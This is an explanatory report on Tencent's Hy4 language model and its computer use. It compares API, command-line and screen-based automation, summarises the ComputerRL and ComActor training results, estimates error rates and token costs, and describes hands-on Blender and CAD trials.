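# Hy4's computer use and the automation of WeChat mini-programs and business software

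## What Hy4 is, and the three ways a program can operate other software

Hy4 is a large language model that Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, released on 4 November 2026. Earlier flagships in Tencent's Hy line took in only text. Hy4 also takes in images, and it is the first in the line capable of computer use, which means operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Tencent said in its press release that the model works with both graphical interfaces (windows, buttons and menus) and the command line, where typed commands run programs and return text. Tencent also trained Hy4 specifically on professional software, such as Blender, a 3D-modelling program, and CAD, the drafting software engineers use.

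It makes sense that vision and computer use arrived together. A model that cannot process images has to rely on a text description of a window, and a lot of software provides a poor description or none.

### From the August preview to the open weights

An early version, Hy4 preview, had come out on 28 August, according to Dotson's *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model* (2026). In *Introducing Hy4 Preview*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) described it as text-only and a big step up in size. Its predecessor, Hy3, released in July, had 295 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the preview and the final Hy4 both have 770 billion.

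Only 49 billion of Hy4's parameters are active at any moment. Tencent explains this arrangement, called a "mixture of experts", in the preview's model card. All but the first of the model's 78 layers contain 256 small sub-networks, the experts, plus one more that is always on. For each token (a word or a piece of one), a layer uses only eight of the 256. So Hy4 needs the storage of a very large model but does the arithmetic of one about a sixteenth the size.

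Hy4's context window, the amount of material the model can take into account at once, is about a million tokens, against 256,000 for Hy3. Long jobs on a computer fill it quickly because every screenshot and every returned result takes up space. In 智东西's *腾讯Hy4开眼了！抢先实测操作微信、3D建模，价格看齐DeepSeek，昇腾生态已联动* (2026), a hands-on test by a Chinese technology outlet with early access, a single 3D-modelling job used half a million tokens.

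According to 财经网's *腾讯混元发布新一代大语言模型 Hy4* (2026), Tencent charges 6 yuan per million input tokens and 18 yuan per million output tokens for Hy4, but only 0.3 yuan per million for input that its servers have recently processed and still hold in a cache. A model working through a task step by step typically rereads its history at every step, so much of its input can be charged at the lower rate.

The same report lists the products that used Hy4 from the first day: Tencent's cloud service TokenHub, the office agent WorkBuddy and its programming counterpart CodeBuddy, the chatbot Yuanbao, the assistant inside WeCom, and the knowledge tool ima. Outside developers could reach it through OpenRouter, Hermes and OpenCode. QQ, two mobile games, a reading app and Tencent News were still connecting it, and WeChat itself is not on the list.

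On launch day, Tencent promised to publish the model's weights "in the coming days", together with a system card, a document on the model's safety tests. The weights are the files that hold the model's parameters and let anyone with enough hardware run it. Tencent released the weights and the card on 20 November. *腾讯混元Hy4正式开源，覆盖四大开源社区* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, lists GitHub, Hugging Face, ModelScope and GitCode as hosts for the files and describes the card as covering evaluation methods, results and known risks. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) confirms that the licence is Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use and modification. The weights were still open on 4 December, when Tencent added a set of the model's mathematical reasoning records, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4数学推理轨迹* (2026).

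Tencent released a smaller model, Hy4 flash, two days before the flagship. Hy4 flash has about 224 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and accepts images as well as text, though its weights come under Tencent's own licence, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026).

Open weights matter more for computer use than for most things a language model does. An agent that works from screenshots captures whatever is on the screen, which in a company may include salaries or customer accounts. A firm that runs the model on its own machines does not have to send those screenshots to Tencent, but the machines are expensive. Willison put the preview's files at 1.56 terabytes, and in its instructions for the preview, Tencent uses eight processors to run even a compressed version.

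### One task by API, by command line and by screen

In this report, an agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. How it operates other software depends on what that software offers. Suppose the owner of a small online shop wants to know how much the shop refunded to customers last week.

An **API** is an interface through which one program calls another directly, without a screen. To total a shop's refunds, the agent sends the shop platform a request that names the kind of record and two dates. The platform checks that the agent has permission and returns a list of refunds with their amounts, which the agent adds up. The exchange doesn't depend on the position or colour of any button, and the format of the reply makes misreading unlikely.

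An API depends on the platform's owner, who has to build it, decide which records it exposes, issue credentials and keep it stable while other people's programs rely on it. 中华网's *小鹅通 ×WorkBuddy* (2026), a promotional text, describes one case. 小鹅通, a Chinese platform for online merchants, had built a connector to WorkBuddy, but the early version handled only content such as articles and videos, so even a capable agent could not fetch a refund through it. Merchants who wanted their orders, settlements and refunds in WorkBuddy had to export each table by hand and load it in. In July 2026 the platform added those records to the connector, and merchants who authorise it can now retrieve them from inside WorkBuddy.

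**Command line.** Now suppose that the shop owner has already exported last week's transactions to a file, `orders.csv`, with one transaction per line, its type in the third column and its amount in the fourth. The agent can type:

`awk -F, '$3=="refund" {s+=$4} END {print s}' orders.csv`

This finds the lines in the file marked as refunds, adds up their amounts and prints the total. It takes a fraction of a second whether the file has fifty lines or fifty thousand, and anyone can check the result by reading the command and running it again.

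This method requires less work from the software's owner than an API does. The program only has to accept typed commands or save its data in a format other tools can read. A developer can start Hy4 preview, for example, with one command, after which other programs call it through an API. But a lot of office software offers neither commands nor a usable export, so an agent can't operate it this way.

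The remaining option is to use the **graphical interface**, as a human employee would. The agent takes a screenshot of the shop's software, finds the refunds tab, clicks it, takes another screenshot, and fills in the two dates. It then reads the amounts off the screen, scrolls down to read more, and adds them up.

This asks for no engineering from the software's owner. The screen already exists, because people need it, and the owner has every reason to keep it working. The permission comes from the person at the computer instead. WorkBuddy, for instance, needs access to the operating system's accessibility functions and to screen recording before it can work this way, as 凤凰网's *WorkBuddy上线电脑操控能力* (2026) explains. (An owner can still object to agents on its screens, and try to keep them out. WeChat has had to decide about exactly this.)

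Operating software through pictures of the screen is slower and less reliable. A task that otherwise takes one request or one line of text becomes a series of small actions, each of which depends on reading a picture correctly. If the program misses a row or misreads a digit, it produces a wrong total that looks just like a correct one. 智东西 found that Hy4 clicked in the right places when it posted a comment in WeChat's desktop application, but so slowly that the outlet showed its recording at twenty times normal speed. Hy4 also took over the mouse, so the tester couldn't use the computer until it had finished.

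An agent with access to all three methods can combine them. Before 小鹅通 extended its connector, an agent could in principle have clicked the export button on the screen and then used a command to add up the amounts in the exported file, instead of reading them off the screen one by one.

### WeChat, WeCom and the software of the office

Much of the interest in Hy4 concerns software in China that has a screen and often little else to offer an outside program.

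WeChat is Tencent's messaging application, with 1.4 billion monthly users according to 虎嗅网's *微信AI这招挺有意思的* (2026), a commentary from June. Many Chinese businesses serve their customers through mini-programs, which are small applications that run inside WeChat without separate installation. A customer might open one to order a coffee or book an appointment. There are several million of them. 虎嗅网 points out that even the order button differs between mini-programs in its position, its appearance and what happens after a tap. Businesses design mini-programs for customers to operate by hand, and have no particular reason to provide another interface for third-party software.

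WeCom, or Enterprise WeChat, is Tencent's workplace version of WeChat. WorkBuddy is Tencent's office agent, which carries out jobs that employees describe in ordinary language, using the files and programs available to it. Tencent said at the launch that Hy4, through WorkBuddy, draws on an employee's WeCom chats, emails, documents, calendars and meetings to track projects and flag deadlines. Tencent owns both products and can connect them however it likes, so this integration is not evidence that Hy4 can navigate other companies' software.

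Companies also run software that Tencent did not make. An ERP (enterprise resource planning) system holds a company's orders, stock and accounts. When a delivery reaches the warehouse, someone records it in the system, which updates the stock figures and the amount owed to the supplier. An approval system routes a request to the people who must sign it off. An expense claim, for example, goes to the employee's manager and, above a certain sum, to the finance department too. Some of these systems have good APIs. Others are old, or the vendor charges extra for the API, or nobody at the company knows how to use it, so a clerk copies numbers from one window into another.

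Commentators connected Hy4 with business software because of work like that clerk's. A model that can read a screen and click can, in principle, do the copying without waiting for anyone to build an API. Hy4 also comes from the company that owns WeChat, WeCom and WorkBuddy, so it is natural to expect it to appear in those products.

On launch day in November, 智东西 showed Hy4 posting the comment in WeChat itself and summing up a work group's messages in about two minutes by opening the application, finding the group and scrolling through it. It also picked up editing notes that were legible only in images. On 20 November, the day the weights came out, WorkBuddy launched computer use as a public beta for Windows and macOS. 凤凰网's report describes it as meant for old business systems and for software with no API, connector or web version. In one of the report's examples, which is close to the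 clerk's job, WorkBuddy checks records between separate warehouse and asset programs, matching them by the number on a goods-received note, and fills in the forms.

Neither event fully supports what commentators have concluded from it. 智东西 tested chats and comments, not mini-programs or company software. The report on WorkBuddy's new feature does not name the model behind it. Hy4 runs in WorkBuddy, but that alone does not show that Hy4 does the clicking. Tencent's description of Hy4's computer use mentions Blender and CAD but no ERP or approval system.

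Hy4 is even less closely connected to mini-programs, because WeChat had begun a different approach five months before Hy4 appeared. On 8 June, WeChat began letting developers open their mini-programs to WeChat AI, its built-in assistant. 虎嗅网 traced the underlying technology to papers by WeChat's own AI researchers, who had trained a separate model, POINTS-GUI-G, to find buttons on a screenshot.

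## How an agent uses the command line and the screen together

Hy4 only produces text. A second program, the harness, takes the screenshots, moves and clicks the mouse, runs the commands and returns the results. When 智东西 had Hy4 post its comment in WeChat, WorkBuddy was the harness.

### The working loop

The model and the harness take turns. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ComputerRL*, describe the exchange in detail for an agent they built at Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company Z.AI. If that agent had to look up a shop's refunds, one turn would go like this:

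1. The harness takes a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels and shrinks it to 1280 by 720. It adds a list of the open windows, the name of the program in front and the result of the previous action.
2. The model checks whether its previous action worked and writes a short plan. The orders page is open, so the refunds tab comes next.
3. The model writes one line of code, such as `click([412, 96], 1, "left")`. This means a single left click, 412 pixels from the left edge and 96 from the top.
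4. The harness carries out the click and takes a new screenshot.
5. The model looks for the refunds page in the new screenshot. If the page hasn't opened, it tries something else.

The model can click, type, drag, scroll, press key combinations, switch windows or wait. The loop is the same when it runs a command on the command line, except that the useful part of the result is text. The loop ends when the model writes `exit(success=True)`, or `exit(success=False)` if it gives up.

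Step 3 depends on grounding, which means finding the place on a screenshot that matches an instruction such as "the refunds tab". A model with the right plan can still fail at this. An icon 24 pixels wide on screen is only 16 pixels wide in the shrunken screenshot. If the model answers in the shrunken screenshot's coordinates, the harness has to multiply them by 1.5, which turns a ten-pixel miss into a fifteen-pixel one. Models learn grounding from screenshots with known button positions. WeChat's researchers have worked on this kind of training.

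Long tasks produce a lot of screenshots, so ComputerRL's harness drops the old ones and keeps only the model's reasoning, its actions and their results. This history shows that the model opened the refunds page, but not what was on it, so the model has to write down any figure it will need later. It can do this with the `quote` action.

Tencent has disclosed little about how Hy4 operates a computer, except that it combines the screen with the command line. *实测腾讯Hy4* (2026), a hands-on test by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that inside WorkBuddy, Hy4 looks at the screen, finds the buttons and menus, clicks, scrolls or types, and continues as the page changes.

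Tencent's announcement does not specify the format of a click, the size of the screenshots or how many old screenshots stay in the model's context. It also does not specify whether Hy4 receives a written list of the buttons and fields in a window. WorkBuddy's request for accessibility access doesn't show that it does, because macOS requires that permission for any program that controls the mouse. Systems like ComputerRL are only a guide to how Hy4 probably handles these details.

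### When to type and when to click

Commands are better for work that is repetitive or has to be exact, like adding up the shop's refunds. A command that fails also tends to print an error message, which can help the model fix the problem. If the model clicks the wrong button, it gets an ordinary-looking screenshot of the wrong page and has to detect the mistake from that.

A command can do a lot of damage quickly. Many programs ask for confirmation when someone clicks "delete", while the usual command for deleting files often doesn't.

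The screen is better when the result has to look right, even if the program accepts commands. The outlet 智东西 asked Hy4 to redesign its website in the style of another site. Hy4 read the HTML of both sites to learn their structure, and took screenshots to assess proportions, visual emphasis and colour, which are hard to judge from code.

An agent can switch between the command line and the screen without a special mechanism because, at every turn, the model chooses from one list of actions that includes clicks, commands and functions. ComputerRL's harness keeps the list short by detecting which program is in front and offering only the functions for that program.

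In one of ComputerRL's successful runs, the agent used both the command line and the screen. It had to record the computer's activity for thirty seconds with the `sar` tool and save the output on the desktop. It opened a terminal and typed the command, then installed the package that contains the tool, entered the password and typed the command again. After waiting thirty seconds, it opened the file manager and clicked on the output file to confirm it was there.

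Hy4 appears to choose in a similar way. When 爱范儿 asked for a 3D scene in Blender, Hy4 checked which version was installed and then used scripts to do the work.

### Training an agent to mix the two

Lai and colleagues call their mixture "API-GUI", but their APIs are ready-made scripts written by a language model, not the kind that a shop platform offers. From example tasks for a program, the model identifies the functions that the tasks require, writes them in Python using existing libraries for that program, and tests and corrects them. The team ended up with 103 functions for six programs, including 27 for the spreadsheet LibreOffice Calc and 11 for the Chrome browser.

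The team measured what these functions contribute using OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop computer tasks. They tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, without further training, first with screen actions only and then with the functions as well. Its success rate rose from 11.2% to 26.2% overall, and from 6.2% to 27.9% in office programs.

The gain was much smaller for tasks that span several programs, such as copying figures from one system into another, from 7.5% to 10.8%. GPT-4o was also poor at clicking, so a model that clicks well would probably gain less from avoiding clicks. The team did not run the same comparison on its own trained agent.

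In the first of three training stages, the agent learned by imitation. The team assembled about 8,000 tasks, each with a program that checks the result, and had several commercial models attempt them. For tasks that no model solved, the team picked a model at random for each action, because different models have different strengths. They kept only the successful attempts, which contained more than 180,000 steps, and trained the agent to reproduce them.

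The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. The agent tried each task 16 times, with over a thousand virtual computers running in parallel. Each correctly formatted step in a successful attempt earned a reward *r* of 1, and each step in a failed attempt earned 0. The training then scored every step against all the steps from the same task:

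*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed and all are the same length, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every step in a successful attempt then scores about +1.7, and every step in a failed one about −0.6. Training makes steps with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. This method is crude because a good click in a failed attempt gets the same −0.6 as the mistake that ruined it, but over many attempts, good clicks appear more often in the successes. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all fail, the agent learns nothing from the task.

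After 180 rounds of this, progress stalled because the agent's attempts had become too similar. The third stage, which the team calls Entropulse, restored some variety. The team had saved the agent's successful attempts throughout the second stage, as it changed, and now trained it to imitate a random selection of them. Then they resumed reinforcement learning for another 180 rounds.

They measured each stage on a model with 14 billion parameters:

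| Stage | All tasks | Tasks across several programs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.2% | 3.3% |
| After imitation | 31.9% | 10.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 42.0% | 16.1% |
| After Entropulse | 41.5% | 18.9% |
| After more reinforcement learning | 45.8% | 27.2% |

Training therefore greatly improved the agent's results on the tasks where the functions alone had helped GPT-4o least, but the agent still failed nearly three-quarters of them.

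The team's best agent, with only 9 billion parameters, scored 48.9% on OSWorld, against 42.9% for OpenAI's computer-using agent. It took at most a third as many steps as the strongest rivals. Its lead was narrower on a revised version of the benchmark, where it scored 48.0% and the nearest rival scored 45.8%. These rivals are from 2025, so the ranking is out of date, but the saving in steps is still relevant.

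A version of the agent that received no images scored 48.1%, almost the same. It worked from a list of the elements on the screen with their type, text, position and size, which the desktop provides through its accessibility functions. So vision adds little when programs provide good accessibility data, but it matters when they don't. ComputerRL's functions may also be unavailable for those programs, because they depend on existing Python libraries.

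Tencent also trained Hy4 through practice. According to DoNews's *腾讯混元Hy4去同福客栈打工，干得怎么样？* (2026), Tencent's model team and cloud division built a sandbox, an isolated practice environment, with several hundred applications that the model used repeatedly. The column gives no scores from before and after this training, so we can't infer from ComputerRL's gains how much Hy4 improved.

### Forty invoices, by clicks and by script

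Suppose an office has forty invoices in one folder, with names like `scan_0017.pdf`. The office wants to rename each file with its invoice date and number and move it to a folder for its supplier.

An agent that uses only the screen has to open each invoice, read it, close it, select the file, press the rename key, type the new name and drag the file to the right folder. That makes six actions per invoice, or 240 in total, though it could save a few by dragging several files at once. It also has to read a long number from a picture of each invoice and type it without a mistake.

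With a command line available, the agent starts by listing the folder and printing the text of one invoice, to see how the invoice labels its details. If all the invoices use the same labels, a short script is enough:

```
for f in *.pdf; do
  t=$(pdftotext "$f" -)
  s=$(echo "$t" | sed -n 's/^Supplier: //p')
  d=$(echo "$t" | sed -n 's/^Date: //p')
  n=$(echo "$t" | sed -n 's/^Invoice no: //p')
  echo mv "$f" "$s/$d $n.pdf"
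done
```

For each file, the script extracts the text, picks out the supplier, date and number, and builds a command to move the file to its new location. The `echo` in the sixth line makes this a trial run, so the script prints each move command instead of running it.

Suppose the printout has 38 sensible names and two blanks. The blanks are for photographs of paper invoices, which contain no text to extract, so the agent has to read them on the screen. It opens each photograph, zooms in on the details, and then closes the viewer. Next it runs a final version of the script, which creates the folders and moves all the files, using the names the agent has just read for the two photographs. Another command confirms that all 40 files have arrived. The agent then opens one supplier's folder on the screen to check that it looks right.

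That comes to five commands and six screen actions, 11 steps instead of 240.

### How errors compound

If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and any failure ruins the task, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 98% per step, the 11-step version of the invoice job succeeds about 80% of the time. A 50-step task, roughly what eight invoices take by clicking, succeeds about 36% of the time. The full 240-step version succeeds less than 1% of the time.

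More accurate clicking helps, but tasks with more steps are still more likely to fail. If each step has a 99.5% chance of success, the chance of completing every step is about 95% for 11 steps, 78% for 50 and 30% for 240.

The formula underestimates the chance of success because it ignores an agent's ability to recover from errors. If the agent notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its mistakes, the chance of getting past a step is *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. With *p* at 98% and *r* at 80%, this is 99.6%, and the 50-step task succeeds about 82% of the time instead of 36%. This improvement makes the check at the end of each turn worthwhile. However, the agent can't repair some mistakes, such as sending a payment to the wrong supplier.

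It also counts a job with one mistake as a complete failure. At 98% per step, an agent that clicks through all forty invoices would file about 35 of them correctly, but nobody would know which five were wrong without checking all forty. A script's mistakes tend to be more uniform. If it reads the due date as the invoice date, it will do so on every invoice, which is worse but much easier to spot.

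Errors also aren't really independent. In one of ComputerRL's failed runs, the agent had to change the colour theme of GIMP, an image editor, from dark to light. It opened a menu, tried twice to click "Preferences", tried the keyboard shortcut and gave up. Whatever caused the first click to fail was still present on the second attempt. Writing a script is also harder than clicking a button, so giving both steps the same 98% overstates how reliable the script is.

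Some failures come from misunderstanding the task rather than from an error at a particular step. ComputerRL's agent once had to add a marker to the end of three lines of text and save them in a file. It typed a command that printed the lines unchanged, and then stopped. The formula gives a two-step task a 96% chance of success, but it doesn't account for this kind of failure.

Failures like this matter more as agents get better at clicking. In *OSWorld2.0*, Yuan, Zhou and Xiong (2026) tested agents on 108 long workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. They found that agents now failed mainly by losing track of constraints, missing information that arrived partway through, guessing when they should have asked the user, and skipping verification, rather than through basic clicking or coding errors. Taking fewer steps would help with some of this, but an agent that forgets a constraint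 can still violate it in a short script.

### What a 50-step task costs

At the list prices that 财经网 reported (6 yuan per million tokens of new input, 0.3 yuan for cached input and 18 yuan for output), the cost of a task depends on how many tokens each step uses, which has to be an assumption here. Say the instructions and the list of available actions take up 5,000 tokens, each step adds 2,000 tokens of screenshot and results, and the model writes 300 tokens per step. (ComputerRL's small agent wrote only about 100.)

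Over 50 steps, the 105,000 new input tokens cost 0.63 yuan and the 15,000 output tokens cost 0.27 yuan. At each step the model also rereads everything that came before, which adds up to about 3.1 million tokens over the task. If all of these are in the cache, they cost 0.92 yuan, bringing the total to about 1.8 yuan. Without the cache, the task would cost more than 19 yuan.

The rereading grows with the square of the number of steps, so it dominates the cost of long tasks. A harness that drops old screenshots, as ComputerRL's does, avoids most of it:

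| Task | Steps | Chance of no error at 98% per step | Cost, all screenshots kept | Cost, old screenshots dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forty invoices, script and a few clicks | 11 | 80% | 0.3 yuan | 0.2 yuan |
| A typical screen task | 50 | 36% | 1.8 yuan | 1.1 yuan |
| Forty invoices, clicks only | 240 | under 1% | 24 yuan | 7 yuan |

In practice the saving would be a little smaller, because the cache works only for unchanged text and removing a screenshot changes the history. The cost also rises if the cache expires during a long pause, such as a wait for someone's approval, because the next step is then billed at the full rate for the whole history.

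Tencent Cloud is charging half price for new input and output until 31 December 2026, according to DoNews. If the cached rate stays at 0.3 yuan, the 50-step task costs about 1.4 yuan at the discounted price.

Two reported figures suggest that the estimate is in the right range, though neither is specifically for operating a screen. EconoTimes' *Hy4 Flash Runs an Automated Task for 0.038 Yuan, Tencent Says* (2026) puts Hy4's cost at about 24 times that of Hy4 flash, which works out at 0.9 yuan per task. On a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, Hy4 cost about $0.78 per task, or roughly 5.5 yuan at seven yuan to the dollar.

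Hy4 flash is far cheaper than Hy4. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy4 flash, cutting AI task costs by 95%* (2026) lists its prices per million tokens as $0.07 for new input, $0.003 for cached input and $0.281 for output. At those rates, the 50-step task costs about two US cents, roughly a twelfth of the price with Hy4. In Tencent's internal tests, the cost per task fell twentyfold. Lower prices alone can't explain that drop, so flash must also have used fewer tokens or had more of them cached. Tencent presents flash as a model for research, slides and spreadsheets. If it makes more mistakes on the screen, they could easily cancel out the savings over 50 steps.

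For most offices, a yuan or two per task is little compared with the cost of a clerk's time. In the first days, Tencent's capacity to run the model limited use more than price did. Hy4 was free in WorkBuddy from 4 to 15 November, within limits that many users reached on the first day. TechNode's *Tencent expands Hy4 inference capacity tenfold as WorkBuddy demand surges* (2026) reports that Tencent said on 5 November it had expanded its capacity to run Hy4 tenfold and raised the free allowances.

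Capacity matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because every turn of the loop is a separate request to the model. An extra two seconds per request is barely noticeable in a chat, but over 240 steps it adds eight minutes, during which the agent may be using the user's mouse. If the agent runs out of allowance halfway through the invoices, twenty will be in the new folders and twenty will still be in the old one.

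## Operating Blender and CAD

Tencent says it trained Hy4 on Blender and CAD programs. These are much harder to operate from screenshots than a shop's refunds page, so agents often write scripts to control them instead.

### Why the screen is a poor guide

CAD toolbars hold dozens of small icons, many without labels, so grounding, or locating the right one on screen, is difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the company's September model, reports a score of 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests grounding on high-resolution screenshots of professional software, up from 76.9% for the company's previous model. But even at 92.7% per click, an agent would get ten clicks in a row right only 47% of the time.

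Depth is also hard to judge in the three-dimensional view because a screenshot is flat. A cup that seems to stand on a table may be hovering half a metre in front of it. Dragging the cup with the mouse usually moves it across the view without changing its depth. To find out where the cup is, the agent has to turn the view and take another screenshot.

Much of the program's state is also easy to miss. In Blender's Object Mode, the G key moves a whole object, but in Edit Mode it moves only the selected corners, which deforms the object. The key's effect can also depend on which panel the mouse pointer is over. A person who has just switched modes remembers doing so, but an agent has to work out the current mode from a small label.

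Finally, engineering parts have to be exact. If a part 300 mm long fills the width of a screenshot 1,280 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 0.23 mm. A hole that is 0.1 mm too narrow for its bolt would look correct in that screenshot.

### What Tencent has said about the training

DoNews reported that Tencent trained Hy4 specifically on Blender, CAD and long tasks across several applications, to improve how the model plans and executes professional work. 凤凰网 also lists the game engines Unreal Engine, Unity and Godot.

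Unlike Blender, CAD is a category of programs, each with its own commands. AutoCAD is widely used for flat drawings, and SolidWorks and Inventor for mechanical parts. Tencent hasn't named the CAD programs or described the training data. It also hasn't said whether Hy4 was trained by clicking or by writing scripts, which matters a lot for these programs.

### Building a table in Blender

Blender comes with `bpy`, a Python interface to the same objects and settings that people change by hand. Suppose a user wants a table 120 cm long, 80 cm wide and 75 cm high. An agent could write this:

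```
import bpy
bpy.data.objects.remove(bpy.data.objects["Cube"])  # default cube

def box(size, centre):
    bpy.ops.mesh.primitive_cube_add(size=1, location=centre)
    bpy.context.object.scale = size

box((1.2, 0.8, 0.04), (0, 0, 0.73))          # table top
for x in (-0.55, 0.55):
    for y in (-0.35, 0.35):
        box((0.05, 0.05, 0.71), (x, y, 0))   # leg

bpy.context.scene.render.filepath = "/tmp/table.png"
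bpy.ops.render.render(write_still=True)
```

The command `blender --background --python table.py` runs the script without opening a window. Blender builds five boxes and saves a picture of them. Blender gives no error message, but the agent looks at the picture and sees the table top floating above the legs.

Blender positions a box by its centre. The script put the centre of each leg at floor level, leaving half of each leg under the floor and a gap of about 36 cm below the table top. The agent changes the `0` in the line for the legs to `0.355`, half the length of a leg. When it runs the script again, the picture shows a table.

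If the legs had been a millimetre too short, the picture would still have looked fine. The agent can catch an error that small by having Blender print the coordinates and comparing the numbers. A good agent also checks the picture, because it can show errors that nobody thought to measure.

### Hy4's two trials in Blender

爱范儿 asked Hy4 for a 3D scene of Singapore as a garden city, and Hy4 built it with scripts. According to the copy of the trial on 凤凰网, Hy4 delivered a native Blender file that opened as a complete view of Marina Bay with about 4,550 objects. The tester found little to criticise and reported no corrections.

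This is a good result for a single request, but it isn't a demanding test of accuracy. A script can use a loop to place a thousand trees as easily as one, and the tester had no reference image for Hy4 to match. 爱范儿 also tested Hy4 on games and office documents, and wrote in its summary of all the trials that complex workflows still took several rounds.

智东西 gave Hy4 a flat picture of Tencent's penguin mascot and asked for a 3D model that could serve as the shell of an AI device, with a slot for a screen in the belly. The first version took 17 minutes and had the red scarf, the round belly and the slot. Hy4 also added holes for a USB-C port, a speaker and a microphone, which the tester hadn't requested.

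The likeness needed more work. Over the next half hour or so, the tester sent screenshots and pointed out differences, and Hy4 revised the model six times. The left eye was the hardest part to fix. In the reference picture it is a white upright oval, but Hy4 kept making a black arc that floated on the face, until it enlarged the reference to four and then eight times its size. Each revision improved the model, and none damaged the openings for the electronics.

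智东西 concluded that Hy4 checks geometry well and appearance poorly. It reasoned that a script can read back individual numbers, such as a width or a position, but these don't show whether a face resembles a drawing. Tencent says Hy4 is still far behind the best closed models at answering questions about images, among other areas.

爱范儿 describes scripts in its trial, and 智东西 had Hy4 install a Blender skill and a connector that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link models to tools. Both trials support Tencent's claim that Hy4 can do useful work in Blender. Neither shows it clicking through Blender's interface, so they provide little evidence of how well it can operate a crowded professional screen.

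OpenAI has made similar claims for GPT-6 Astra, with more examples. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports the company's claim that Astra can create an animated car transmission in Blender and FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program. Creative Bloq's *Even just the advert for ChatGPT 6 Astra is creating controversy* describes a demonstration in which Astra models a house in Blender and turns it into a walkable scene in Unreal Engine 5. But companies choose their own demonstrations, and OpenAI describes its training for professional environments about as vaguely as Tencent does. The Hy4 trials are more informative in one respect, because outside testers chose the tasks and 智东西 reported what went wrong.

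### Why a CAD part has to stay editable

Vague feedback can work when the goal is an illustration. Willison had a model draw a pelican on a bicycle through Blender's Python interface, and one of his two follow-up requests was "OK make it a whole lot better". Engineers can't work with such vague requests, and they need more from the file than a correct shape.

A parametric CAD file stores the steps that produced a part, along with their dimensions. To model a metal bracket, for example, a designer draws a rectangle 80 mm by 50 mm, makes it 6 mm thick, and adds a hole 10 mm from the right-hand edge. If the bracket later has to be 100 mm long, the designer changes only the length, and the program repeats the steps, keeping the hole 10 mm from the right-hand edge.

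An agent could instead place the hole 70 mm from the left-hand edge. The bracket would look and measure the same at first. But if someone later lengthened it to 100 mm, the hole would stay where it was, 30 mm from the right-hand edge instead of 10 mm.

The order of the steps matters too. If a designer rounds the outer edges of a plastic box and then hollows it out, the wall stays even because the inside follows the rounded outside. If the designer hollows it first, rounding the edges makes the wall thinner at the corners. So an agent has to plan how to build the part as well as what it should look like.

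### ComCADBench: from clicks to scripts

Many Windows programs let other programs control them through the Component Object Model (COM), a Microsoft standard. A COM-enabled program presents its contents as objects with properties and commands. For example, a Python script can draw a line in AutoCAD by calling `AddLine` with two points, without finding the line tool or clicking on the drawing. COM is therefore a kind of API, but the software's owner has usually built it already, and it works on the user's own computer.

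*ComAct* (Ai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with clicking. Its benchmark, ComCADBench, has 1,000 tasks in SolidWorks, Inventor and AutoCAD. Of these, 400 are single jobs (200 parts to model, 100 assemblies and 100 flat sketches). The other 600 combine jobs, and the agent has to get every stage right. It might model a part and then edit it, produce an engineering drawing of it or calculate its mass, or assemble several parts and check whether any collide.

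For parts and assemblies, the team compared the agent's shape with the correct one by Chamfer distance, which is the average distance from points on the surface of each shape to the nearest point on the other. A part passes if this distance is at most 0.001. The limit for flat sketches is so small that they have to match almost perfectly. Drawings need all the required views and labels, and calculated properties have to match the reference values.

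The agents that used the screen had up to 35 turns, and they completed no tasks at all. Agents that wrote COM scripts could revise them up to five times, using a screenshot and any error messages. The success rates for the single jobs were:

| Agent and method | SolidWorks parts | Inventor parts | Inventor assemblies | AutoCAD sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, screen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
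| GPT-5, COM | 7% | 21% | 2% | 33% |
| GPT-5, COM with a worked example | 36% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, COM with a worked example | 74% | 60% | 55% | 88% |
| ComActor, COM | 81% | 89% | 88% | 86% |

COM alone helped GPT-5 most with sketches, which are mostly lists of lines and arcs with coordinates. Parts require the agent to keep track of several coordinate systems and earlier steps. The interfaces are also very large. The team collected more than 12,000 documentation entries for SolidWorks and more than 24,000 for Inventor, and untrained models often call commands that don't exist. One worked example helped a lot with this.

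The team also tried looking up relevant documentation for the model and concluded that this was counterproductive, though their figures are mixed. GPT-5's success rate fell from 7% to 6% on SolidWorks parts, but rose from 21% to 36% on Inventor parts and from 2% to 52% on assemblies.

Many scripts ran without errors but produced the wrong shape. When GPT-5 was given a worked example, its scripts ran without errors for 64% of the SolidWorks parts, but only 36% of the parts were correct. This is more dangerous than a crash because the user gets a file that looks right.

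#### How the team trained ComActor

ComActor is the team's own agent, built on an open model with 9 billion parameters. Like ComputerRL's agent, it learned first by imitation and then by practice. It trained on 12,000 pairs of instructions and working scripts, then on 30,000 examples with several rounds of correction. Many of these examples were failed attempts that a stronger model had diagnosed and repaired.

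For the last stage, the team picked 2,156 tasks in which the agent's script ran but the result was wrong. ComputerRL's reward was all or nothing, whereas ComActor got partial credit for shapes that were nearly right. If *d* is the Chamfer distance, *a* the limit for a near-perfect shape and *b* the limit for a failure, then between those limits the reward is:

*R* = 1 − 0.99 × (log *d* − log *a*) / (log *b* − log *a*)

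The reward is 1 when the distance is below *a* and 0 when it is above *b*. If *a* were 0.001 and *b* were 0.1, a shape with a distance of 0.01 would earn about 0.5. So even when all four of the agent's attempts at a task fail, training can still reinforce the closest one.

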